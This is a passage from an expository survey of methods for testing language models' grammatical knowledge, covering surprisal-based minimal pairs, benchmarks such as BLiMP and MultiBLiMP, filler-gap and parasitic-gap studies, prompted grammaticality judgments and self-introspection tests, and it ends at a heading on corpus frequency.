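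The alternative is to compare surprisal at one critical word. The experimenter can keep the opening and change the word ("The cat eats" and *"The cat eat") or change the opening and keep the word ("The cat eats" and *"The cats eats"). An advantage of keeping the word is that its overall frequency cancels out of the comparison.

Whole-sentence scores also include everything after the critical word, which can hide a mistake. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and *"The cats is numerous". Suppose a model gives these surprisals (the numbers are invented):

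| Sentence | "are" or "is" | "numerous" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats are numerous | 5 bits | 7 bits | 12 bits |
| *The cats is numerous | 4 bits | 15 bits | 19 bits |

When whole sentences are scored, a model can get the pair "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous" right even if it wrongly makes "is" more probable than "are" after "The cats", because "numerous" rarely follows "is". Later words can also make a model get a pair wrong after it has preferred the correct verb. Warstadt and colleagues found similar averages across scoring methods, but Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences. Its predictions for the irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference at the critical word.

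Scoring a critical word only works if the error is already apparent at that word. *"I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" is ungrammatical as a complete sentence because "what" has no gap, but adding "with" at the end makes it grammatical. A model that assigns low surprisal to "the gazelle" has therefore not made a mistake. Many apparent errors can be resolved by later words in this way, so experimenters have to find the point where no grammatical continuation is left.

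Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a preference, so a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.5001 and the other 0.4999 gets full credit. Some researchers therefore report the surprisal difference in bits instead.

### From agreement to broad benchmarks

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced minimal pairs as a test for language models in 2016. According to Jumelet and colleagues, the three researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. The models of the time had considerable difficulty when the verb was far from its subject or when an attractor came between them. In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Linzen instead generated sentences from small grammars, so they could choose the phrases and clauses between subject and verb. They also tested reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, and called the method targeted syntactic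 evaluation.

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) presents 34 test suites, which are associated with the online platform SyntaxGym. The suites measure surprisal at critical words or phrases, and most compare four versions of each sentence. One suite uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", where readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". A model passes an item only if "found" becomes less surprising when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", becomes less surprising when "who was" is added before "kicked", and if adding "who was" reduces surprisal less when "forgotten" is already in place. Because a model must meet several conditions to pass, random guessing scores about 25% overall. Among models trained on 1 to 42 million tokens, the type of network affected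 scores more than the amount of training text.

The other collection was BLiMP. The table gives some of its first results as percentages. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. The last row gives the results for individual human judges.

| | All sets | Subject-verb agreement | Filler-gap dependencies | Negative polarity items | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 61.2 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
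| LSTM | 69.8 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| People | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

GPT-2's accuracy on agreement was close to people's, but it fell by 22 percentage points when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake". The LSTM's accuracy fell by 20 points and Transformer-XL's by only 5. The nearest noun clearly influenced all three models, but they stayed above chance, so they were not relying on it alone.

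Warstadt and colleagues found that in the filler-gap sets, the models mostly succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence had a filler without a gap, and failed when it had a gap without a filler. The ungrammatical sentence contains a word such as "what" in the first kind of pair and "that" in the second, so a model that favored "that", the more common word in this position, would produce the same pattern without linking fillers to gaps. If the benchmark had included only the first kind of pair, the models would have appeared to know the rule.

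### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models make few errors on tests of English agreement. Jumelet and colleagues tested models on MultiBLiMP, which has more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. The largest base versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 got between 98.6% and 99.5% of the English pairs right. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tied for the best average across all the languages, at 90.2%. The Llama model averaged 97.8% on the languages most common on the web and 81.1% on the least common.

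Jumelet and colleagues also tested the Goldfish models, which have only 125 million parameters and are each trained on a single language. On 14 languages, a Goldfish model was significantly better than every large model, so the rarer languages are not too difficult for neural networks in general. The large models were probably trained on too little text in these languages, or had too little capacity devoted to them.

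Post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points when model size and family were held constant. Attractors still reduced the models' preference for the correct verb form, but distance between the subject and verb did not. The models also did worse when the tokenizer split the correct form into more pieces than the incorrect one, a difference unrelated to grammar.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement, "fairly simple". *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items and compares six models on both benchmarks. The models averaged 87.5% on polarity items and 98.6% on agreement in Greek, and 66.7% and 86.4% in Icelandic. The Icelandic polarity average comes from only 47 pairs and depends heavily on EuroLLM, which got 6.4% of them right. Guessing would get about half right, so something must have pushed EuroLLM consistently toward the ungrammatical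 sentence, perhaps the frequency of particular words. Without EuroLLM, the gap between the two benchmarks in Icelandic shrinks from about 20 points to 11.

Tests with more than two options can reveal such biases directly. In Georgian, the form of a noun depends on its role in the sentence and on the tense of the verb. "Father" is *mama* in "Father builds a house" but *mamam* in "Father built a house", because the subject of a transitive verb takes the ergative case in the past tense. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, Gallagher and Heyer (2026) tested seven models on 370 items, each with the nominative, dative and ergative forms of a noun. The correct form had to be more probable than both of the others, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They scored the five masked models on the noun alone, and all seven models on the whole sentence.

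| Correct case | Accuracy on the noun | Accuracy on the sentence | Occurrences in the treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | 88.6% | 67.3% | 11,438 |
| Dative | 48.8% | 32.3% | 10,034 |
| Ergative | 24.4% | 27.1% | 475 |

When the models got an item wrong, they chose the nominative 83% of the time for dative items and 74% of the time for ergative items. A model that always chose the nominative would get every nominative item right, so the 88.6% nominative score in the table is weak evidence that the models had learned the case system. Gallagher and Heyer relate the order of the scores to how often each case occurs. This is plausible for the ergative, but the dative is almost as common as the nominative and its scores are far lower. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, still got 84% of the ergative items right.

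The scoring method had a large effect on the results. HPLT-BERT-ka, a masked model trained only on Georgian, chose the right form for the nominative subject of a transitive verb 100% of the time when the researchers scored only the noun, but 54% of the time when they scored the whole sentence. Scoring only the noun would put left-to-right models at a disadvantage, because the verb that determines the case often comes later in the sentence.

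### The wh-licensing score

A single pair can test only one side of a filler-gap dependency, either that gaps need fillers or that fillers need gaps, and BLiMP's results show how a preference for "that" can look like knowledge of the rule. The solution is to cross the two factors and measure surprisal after the choice between "what" and "that" has already been made. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, use sentences that begin "I know what the lion devoured" or "I know that the lion devoured". The next word is either "yesterday", which shows that the object is missing, or the start of an object, "the gazelle". Suppose that a model gives these surprisals (again invented):

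| Opening | "yesterday" (gap) | "the gazelle" (no gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured … | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured … | 3 bits | 8 bits |

The filler makes the gap 9 − 3 = 6 bits less surprising. It makes the object more surprising, so the same subtraction gives 2 − 8 = −6 bits. The wh-licensing score is the difference between these two differences:

[S(gap, that) − S(gap, what)] − [S(no gap, that) − S(no gap, what)] = (9 − 3) − (2 − 8) = 12 bits

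Each word is compared only with itself, so its frequency cancels out. If "yesterday" were 10 bits more surprising in both contexts, the first difference would still be 19 − 13 = 6 bits.

The first difference also has a direct interpretation. After "devoured", "yesterday" is possible only if there is a gap, so in a context C

P(yesterday | C) = P(gap | C) × P(yesterday | gap, C)

If the last factor is the same after "what" and "that", it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The remaining ratio is P(gap | what) / P(gap | that), and a difference of 6 bits means that the model makes a gap 64 times as probable after "what" as after "that". This argument requires a verb that must have an object. "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical, so "yesterday" after "ate" would not reveal a gap.

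The second difference is less closely tied to grammar, because the gap may still come later. A large effect shows that the model predicted a gap at that point, but a small one does not show that it failed to learn the rule. A combined effect of 12 bits could also come entirely from one difference, as in (15 − 3) − (2 − 2). Wilcox and colleagues therefore plot the two differences separately, as well as testing whether the combined effect is significant.

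### Filler-gap dependencies and islands

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs, GPT-2 and GPT-3, with a 5-gram model as a baseline. All four neural models showed the expected pattern for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition, but the 5-gram model did not. Gap frequency does not fully explain the result. Newspaper text has about twice as many gaps in subject position as in object position, yet GPT-2 and both LSTMs showed the strongest effect for object gaps.

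A model could still pass these tests by expecting a gap anywhere after a filler. To check for this, the researchers used sentences in which the filler belongs to an embedded clause but the gap is outside it, as in *"The fact that she knows who the witness surprised the judge shocked __ during the trial". The filler had less effect here in all four neural models, although GPT-3's response to the gap itself did not fit the rule. Distance alone does not explain the drop in the other three. When Wilcox and colleagues put up to five clauses between filler and gap, as in "who the footman believed the countess offended __", all four models still showed a significant effect, though it weakened with depth. Such sentences are very rare. A search of about 100,000 sentences of speech around children found only nine with four layers of embedding.

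The same measure can test for islands. If a model has learned that a filler cannot be linked to a gap inside an island, the filler should have no effect there, and the wh-licensing score should drop to about zero. In *"I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed __", the gap is in an adjunct clause, which is an island. Compared with a matching sentence without the island, the score fell significantly in all four neural models. For GPT-2 and both LSTMs, the filler no longer had a reliable effect on the gap, but in all the models it still made a filled object slightly more surprising. Gaps inside complex noun phrases, such as "the painting that depicted __", also produced a significant drop in every neural model. When "that" introduced the clause, however, the filler's effect disappeared only in the larger LSTM. The models seem to have learned that gaps are less likely inside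 these structures, which is weaker than a rule that forbids them.

A simpler explanation for such a drop might be that complicated structures prevent any information from getting through. Wilcox and colleagues checked this with gendered nouns. After "The actress got mad after they insulted", a model should assign a higher probability to "her" than to "his", which requires carrying gender information across the same island boundary. This preference was just as strong inside the adjunct clause as outside it, and the same was true of complex noun phrases. Whatever weakens the link between filler and gap is therefore specific to that kind of dependency, or at least does not affect pronouns.

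The study covered seven kinds of island, including coordination, which needs separate treatment because some continuations make the sentence grammatical. According to Futrell, the models acquired sophisticated generalizations about fillers, gaps and islands but failed in some cases. One of the LSTMs was trained on only 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, comparable to the number of words a child hears in about eight years, so the results matter for the debate about innate knowledge of grammar.

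### Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that these tests were too easy. They chose two constructions in which a second gap makes an otherwise forbidden one acceptable. The first is the parasitic gap:

- I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.
- *I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon.

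The first gap is inside the subject, which is an island, so that gap is acceptable only if there is another gap after "annoy". The second construction is across-the-board movement, where both halves of a coordination have a gap, as in "I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon".

Lan and colleagues tested seven models on 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They first compared the surprisal of "soon" and "you" (or similar words) after the same opening with "who". GPT-3 favored the grammatical continuation in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. The other six models scored at most 18.1% and 30.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they consistently favored the ungrammatical continuation.

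They recognized that a general preference for words like "you" could cause this, so in a second comparison they tested only whether the preference for a gap was stronger after "who" than after "that". Nearly all the scores rose, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, the two models trained on the most text, did convincingly well. A Transformer trained on Wikipedia still got only 14.4% of the parasitic-gap items right.

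One of their items shows what these comparisons measure. The surprisals are from GPT-2, as Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock report in *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025):

| Opening | "you" (no gap) | "soon" (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to __ is about to bother … | 4.14 bits | 22.98 bits |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother … | 5.77 bits | 23.34 bits |

In the first comparison, "soon" has a surprisal almost 19 bits higher than "you". But the gap is also almost 18 bits after "that", so nearly all of the difference comes from the words themselves. Across all the parasitic-gap items, Pistotti and colleagues found an average difference of about 11.5 bits between the adverbs and the objects.

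The second comparison uses the same arithmetic as the wh-licensing score and gives (23.34 − 22.98) − (5.77 − 4.14) = −1.27 bits for this item. GPT-2 fails again. With the filler, the gap is 0.36 bits less surprising, as it should be, but "you" is also 1.63 bits less surprising, when it should be more surprising. The cause is unclear because the filler is not the only difference between the two openings. The version with "that" also has "Jennifer" where the other has a gap.

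### The reanalysis with direct minimal pairs

To separate these factors, Pistotti and colleagues wrote new items with all eight combinations of filler, first gap and second gap, such as "The investigators know who the story about __ is likely to damage __ severely". They changed only "who" to "that" and measured surprisal at the same word or phrase in both versions. The table gives the average change in GPT-2's surprisal caused by the filler, over 33 items.

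| First position ("the story about …") | Second position ("damage …") | Effect of "who" |
|---|---|---|
| gap | gap | −2.61 bits |
| filled | gap | −3.50 bits |
| gap | filled | +1.32 bits |
| filled | filled | +4.22 bits |

The filler made a gap in the second position less surprising and an object there more surprising, whether or not the first position was filled. All four effects were highly significant. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robustly learned how fillers license gaps, even in sentences with parasitic gaps.

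That conclusion is only partly justified. A model that applied the ordinary filler-gap rule regardless of the first gap would show the same four effects. The rule specific to parasitic gaps is that a gap inside the subject cannot satisfy "who" by itself, so the second gap is required whether the first position is filled or a gap. A model that had fully learned this should predict the second gap about equally strongly in both cases. The effects in the table add up to a wh-licensing score of 7.7 bits when the first position is filled, but only 3.9 bits when it is a gap. GPT-2 seems to treat the first gap as partly satisfying "who". This comparison is also imperfect, because the version with "that" and a gap in the subject is already ungrammatical before the second position.

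The new sentences also changed the results on Lan and colleagues' own measures, where guessing would give 50%:

| Comparison | GPT-2 on the original items | GPT-2 on the new items |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap more probable than an object after "who"? | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Is the preference for a gap stronger after "who" than after "that"? | 68.8% | 87.9% |

The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the disagreement. A companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), criticizes the original items for ambiguous words, complicated noun phrases and other possible ways to repair the ungrammatical versions. The opening "I know who John's talking to" probably illustrates the first problem. Most readers will take "John's" as "John is", so the sentence is complete at that point and the filler "who" is no longer available to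 fill a later gap.

The direct comparison after "who" tests whether the model would continue the sentence grammatically, but word frequency also affects the result. Changing only the filler removes the effect of frequency, but a model can pass this test while still giving most of the probability to the ungrammatical continuation. GPT-2 can therefore be sensitive to the filler and still score at chance on the direct comparison, as it did with the new items.

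Lan and colleagues count the items on which a model succeeds, while psycholinguists usually test whether an effect is reliable on average. Futrell argues that if Lan and colleagues' results were human reading times, researchers would take them as evidence that the readers knew the dependency. He adds that even a real failure would not undermine the findings on simpler constructions, since linguists disagree about whether parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement require additional rules.

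Newer models may have no difficulty with parasitic gaps. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the English examples, though that study collected judgments instead of measuring surprisal. Results from GPT-3 and GPT-4 cannot establish what a learner could acquire from the amount of language a child hears, because both models were trained on vastly more text.

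### Adding the missing evidence

Lan and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they were poor learners or because their training text contained too little evidence. They added 200 sentences with the two constructions and their counterparts with "that" to the Wikipedia text and retrained the Transformer. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the model could not pass by memorizing them.

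| Construction and comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board, gap against object after "who" | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, "who" against "that" | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gap, gap against object after "who" | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gap, "who" against "that" | 14.4% | 65.5% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the network could learn the constructions but that ordinary text contains too little evidence for them. They trained only one model on the enriched text, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

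A shallower explanation also fits the results. In the added sentences, "who" always went with gaps and "that" with filled objects. A model could improve on the second comparison just by learning that adverbs such as "soon" are more likely after "who" and objects after "that", anywhere in the sentence. This would also explain why accuracy rose so much more on the second comparison than on the first. Lan and colleagues mention this possibility for their measure but set it aside. Adding ordinary filler-gap sentences with the same words, but no parasitic gaps, would help distinguish the two explanations.

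## Asking models for grammaticality judgments

Linguists usually find out whether a sentence is grammatical by asking speakers, and they can ask a language model the same question in a prompt. The prompt may ask for a yes or no about one sentence, a rating on a scale, or a choice between two sentences. Researchers call such prompts metalinguistic because they are questions about language. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) compares ChatGPT with people on 148 grammatical phenomena, using two kinds of rating and a choice between sentences.

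This method is attractive because people and models can take the same test. But a model's answer depends on how it handles the question as well as the sentence, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same 80 sentences.

### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT. The test sentences, half of them grammatical, covered eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, negative polarity items, adverb order and center embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which gave 800 answers per model. They also asked 80 native speakers, ten for each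 phenomenon, who judged each of their sentences ten times.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half of the sentences were grammatical. Davinci3 did well on grammatical sentences mostly because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. The models' answers still contained some information about grammar, since each model accepted grammatical sentences 11 to 18 percentage points more often than ungrammatical ones. People were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, but the difference on grammatical sentences was not significant.

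The models' answers to the same sentence also varied. On average, 1.84 of the ten differed from the model's more frequent answer. People became more accurate and more consistent as a sentence was repeated, but the models showed no such general improvement. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had learned neither the rules of grammar nor the meanings of words.

The instability is weaker evidence for this than the bias toward "yes" is, because at default settings the software chooses each answer partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, about two answers in ten will be "no", even though the model has not changed between trials.

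Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by scoring the same constructions with probabilities. They made each sentence into a minimal pair and checked which member was more probable. Davinci2 and davinci3 now scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, where people had been right only 47.1% of the time. The differences in surprisal also predicted how often people had accepted each sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

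Hu and colleagues also questioned the original answer key. For example, 43% of participants had accepted adverb orders like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counts as ungrammatical. They also noticed that participants had to choose between two responses, while the models could answer freely. When they gave the models the participants' exact instructions, to respond with C for correct or N for not correct, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2. Both models still scored near chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original key.

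In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the reanalysis used pairs and that more than half of its sentences were new. They also found that it had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C", although this looks more like a continuation of the sentence than a judgment. They give only this example, so it is hard to tell how much such answers affected the scores.

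The two sets of results are compatible. Davinci2 and davinci3 nearly always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, though their answers to questions about single sentences were little better than chance. But the reanalysis replaced both answers with probabilities and single sentences with pairs. The surprisal cutoffs that Leivada and colleagues tried on the same models classified only 58% to 60% of single sentences correctly, about the same as the models' answers. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using pairs. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers also need to ask the models about pairs.

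### What answering requires besides grammar

Hu and Levy (2023) had already made this comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP. They tested three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, asked it whether each was a good sentence of English, and asked it which was better. Comparing probabilities was nearly always the most accurate method. Asking the model to choose between the two sentences worked better than asking about each separately, at least for the models that scored above chance.

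Researchers can directly measure the probabilities a model gives "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They can also quote that phrase in a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that did this second task perfectly would give each word the same probability in both cases. To do so, it has to interpret the question and apply it to the quoted phrase, and a failure at either step can change the probabilities. Hu and Levy found that answers generally agreed less with direct measurements as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

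Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot keep all the information in mind. They call these extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that such demands would lower the scores of the least capable models most. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of numbered sentences and asked for the number of the more grammatical one, averaging over both orders of presentation.

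The gap between probabilities and answers was generally smaller in larger models, but the evidence for grammar is modest (p = 0.046). In two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, prompted accuracy stayed close to chance at every size tested. The effect of size was clearer for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). In OLMo 7B, direct word prediction leveled off early in training, while prompted prediction kept improving. All 13 models were base models, which probably made the questions harder for them.

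Researchers can remove one of these obstacles, the bias toward "yes", by comparing a model's answers to two sentences instead of scoring each answer separately. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a grammatical sentence and 0.80 for its ungrammatical counterpart. If each answer is scored by whether "yes" is more probable than "no", the model gets only the grammatical sentence right. If "yes" only has to be more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the other, the model gets the pair right. The bias cancels out in this comparison, as word frequency does in a minimal pair. But the comparison does not test whether the model would reject the ungrammatical sentence, which is what Dentella and colleagues wanted to know.

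### Judgments by larger and newer models

Large models' answers can be more accurate than their sentence probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by sentence probabilities, and those with 70 billion or more did better when asked directly about grammaticality. Task demands, meaning the extra skills needed to answer a question, can explain why the gap closes but not why it reverses. If answering required the same knowledge of grammar plus those skills, answers could at best match the probabilities.

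This is partly because sentence probabilities can become a poorer measure after instruction training. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. It scored models both by sentence probability and by whether "yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three word-frequency levels.

| Model | Version | Sentence probability | Yes/no question |
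|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | instruction-trained | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | instruction-trained | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | instruction-trained | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The instruction-trained Gemma model gave the best answers of any model tested, although it would seem to have learned little grammar if judged only by its sentence probabilities. White and Arase suggest that after instruction training, the probability of a sentence on its own partly reflects the format and style of dialogue. They say this training consistently lowered accuracy as measured by probability, although Llama's score rose by about one point. Among the smaller base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored about four or five points higher on the yes/no question than by probability.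 Mistral 7B scored lower on the question (73.0% against 78.1%), and a small Gemma 4 model was close to chance on it.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to problems with the benchmark. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs that overrepresented the sets where models had trouble with rare words. At least two of the three chose the intended sentence in only 82.4% of the pairs, and many of the other pairs contained words the speakers did not know.

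In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found another reason why answers can be more accurate. The study is about focus, the part of a sentence that a speaker stresses. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Both sentences are grammatical, so the pair tests whether a model links stress to meaning in context. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, boldface and italics. The 17 models were all instruction-trained and had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

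Sentence probabilities were more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than the models' answers in the smaller ones. Larger models generally gave better answers, especially when the prompt showed both sentences and asked the model to choose one. These choices were significantly more accurate than probabilities in Qwen3.5 27B and in the Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters. The largest Gemma model reached 95.3%, the best score in the experiment. However, the two models that use only some of their parameters for each token did worse than smaller models in their families.

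Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write boldface or capitals without a reason, so the probabilities of sentences containing them are a noisy measure. In a prompt, the stress is already part of the input, and the model only has to choose between two sentences. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". The accuracy of the probability measure stayed above chance in every model but fell more than the accuracy of prompted choices. Prompted choices were significantly better in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with the usual markers. This supports the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. Both sentences in a pair contain the same marker, so if its probability were equally low everywhere, the effect would cancel. To affect the comparison, the marker's probability must also vary with the word or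 its position.

### Whether answers report a model's own knowledge

Linguists treat a speaker's rejection of a sentence as evidence about the grammar the speaker uses. This assumes introspection, meaning that the speaker draws on that grammar to make the judgment. A model could instead answer correctly by drawing on material about grammar in its training text, such as textbooks and corrected essays.

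A close match between a model's answers and its sentence probabilities would not rule this out, because both could simply be correct. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. Better prediction would still not be enough if the other model had learned from different text, because any two measurements of one model tend to be alike. The critical comparison is with a very similar model, such as one of the same design that began training from different random values.

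The researchers used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight prompts. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence over the other, both in its probabilities and in its answers to the prompts. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. They excluded pairs on which nearly all models agreed, leaving 294. If models introspect, a model's answers should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model.

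A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of nearly identical models or other models in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, only for unrelated models. A second experiment on word prediction, which included nonsense sentences and random word sequences, also showed no advantage for a model's own probabilities, and neither did an analysis of the large models alone.

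This is a null result, and the correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25 even within a model, which left little room for a self-advantage to appear. The models also had no special training in self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character, did so better than other models trained on the same facts. But that advantage did not extend to predicting whether a hint would influence their answers, and the models failed on some features of longer responses. Models may therefore be able to learn some self-prediction, but there is no good evidence that they use it when they judge grammar, so an accurate answer is not yet evidence of how a model generates sentences.

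### Explicit linguistic analysis

Researchers can also ask a model to analyze a sentence as a linguist would. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave such tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. They wrote new sentences so that the models could not repeat published analyses. For instance, "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or wanted a woman expelled, and the models had to draw a tree diagram for each reading.

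Another task was to draw trees for sentences with recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same type. A third was to mark the original position of a moved phrase, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?". The last was to find the rule behind a sound change in 30 invented languages, each with 40 words. Three linguistics students graded the answers, and the majority grade counted.

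| Task (30 items each) | o1-preview | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | at most 33% |
| Tree for a recursive sentence | 87% | about 36% |
| Tree showing movement | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Context in which a sound changes | 63% | below 14% |

All four models were good at recognizing that a sentence was ambiguous, but every test sentence was ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The trees are much better evidence. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1-preview correctly added another clause in the middle, about a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired. In Dentella and colleagues' test, earlier models had performed at chance when recognizing grammatical sentences of this type.

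Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better because of its chain of reasoning, but it also differed from the other models in other ways. Far stronger models have followed since its release in September 2024, so its scores are best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do. A model that produces a correct tree can apply linguistic theory to a new sentence, but it may not compute the same tree when it predicts the next word.

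### What each measure captures

The method researchers use often depends on their access to the model. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues note that most commercial models do not provide the scores their analysis needs. Even their prompted test relied on the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". With many closed models, researchers can collect only written answers, so they cannot compare probabilities to cancel a bias toward "yes". They can instead include equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, swap the order of the options and ask repeatedly. Even with these controls, a model may answer wrongly because of how the question is asked rather than because it lacks the relevant knowledge of grammar.

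Hu and Levy propose treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. The instruction-trained Gemma model is a problem for this proposal, because its answers showed sensitivity to grammar that its sentence probabilities mostly did not. Pasternak prefers an analogy with production and comprehension, in which probabilities show what a model tends to write and prompts show how it interprets the text it receives.

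The constructions that are difficult also differ between the two measures. White and Arase tested six base models on common words. On one set of sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", average accuracy was 65.3% by probability and 90.5% by yes/no answers. On a set of long-distance dependencies with a gap in subject position, it was 95.7% by probability and 75.5% by yes/no answers. If the answers were only a noisier version of the probabilities, they would be less accurate on both sets.

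Probability comparisons therefore measure how grammar affects the text a model is likely to produce. A model's answers to questions about grammaticality measure how well it can classify sentences, and its tree diagrams measure how well it can apply a theory of grammar. Probes like the one Wang and colleagues trained measure the information about grammaticality in a model's internal states.

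## Corpus counts and what models learn about rare constructions

A model that passes a test of some construction may have been trained on millions of examples of it or only a handful. Researchers can't tell which from the score, so they count the construction in a corpus, a large collection of text, to estimate how much direct evidence the model had. Rare constructions are especially informative because a model that handles them well may be relying on what it learned from other sentences.

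### A rare construction with strict rules

Potts studied the pattern in "Happy though we were with the idea, we decided not to pursue it". *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* treats "though" as a preposition and calls the pattern Preposing in PP (prepositional phrase). The predicate "happy" comes before "though" and leaves a gap after "were", so the pattern is a filler-gap dependency with "happy" as the filler.

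Only "though" and "as" allow the pattern. "Though it was bad" and "although it was bad" mean the same thing, but "bad though it was" is grammatical and *"bad although it was" is not. A preposed noun usually loses its article, as in "great warrior though he is". But almost any predicate can come first, including "tempted to run", and the gap can be in a lower clause, as in "heart-felt though she knew it was".

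In 2000 the linguist Geoffrey Pullum offered his students a dollar for each real example in which the gap was inside a lower finite clause (one with a tensed verb). Potts, one of the students, found a first example in 2002 in a biography of the physicist Richard Feynman.

### Estimating its frequency

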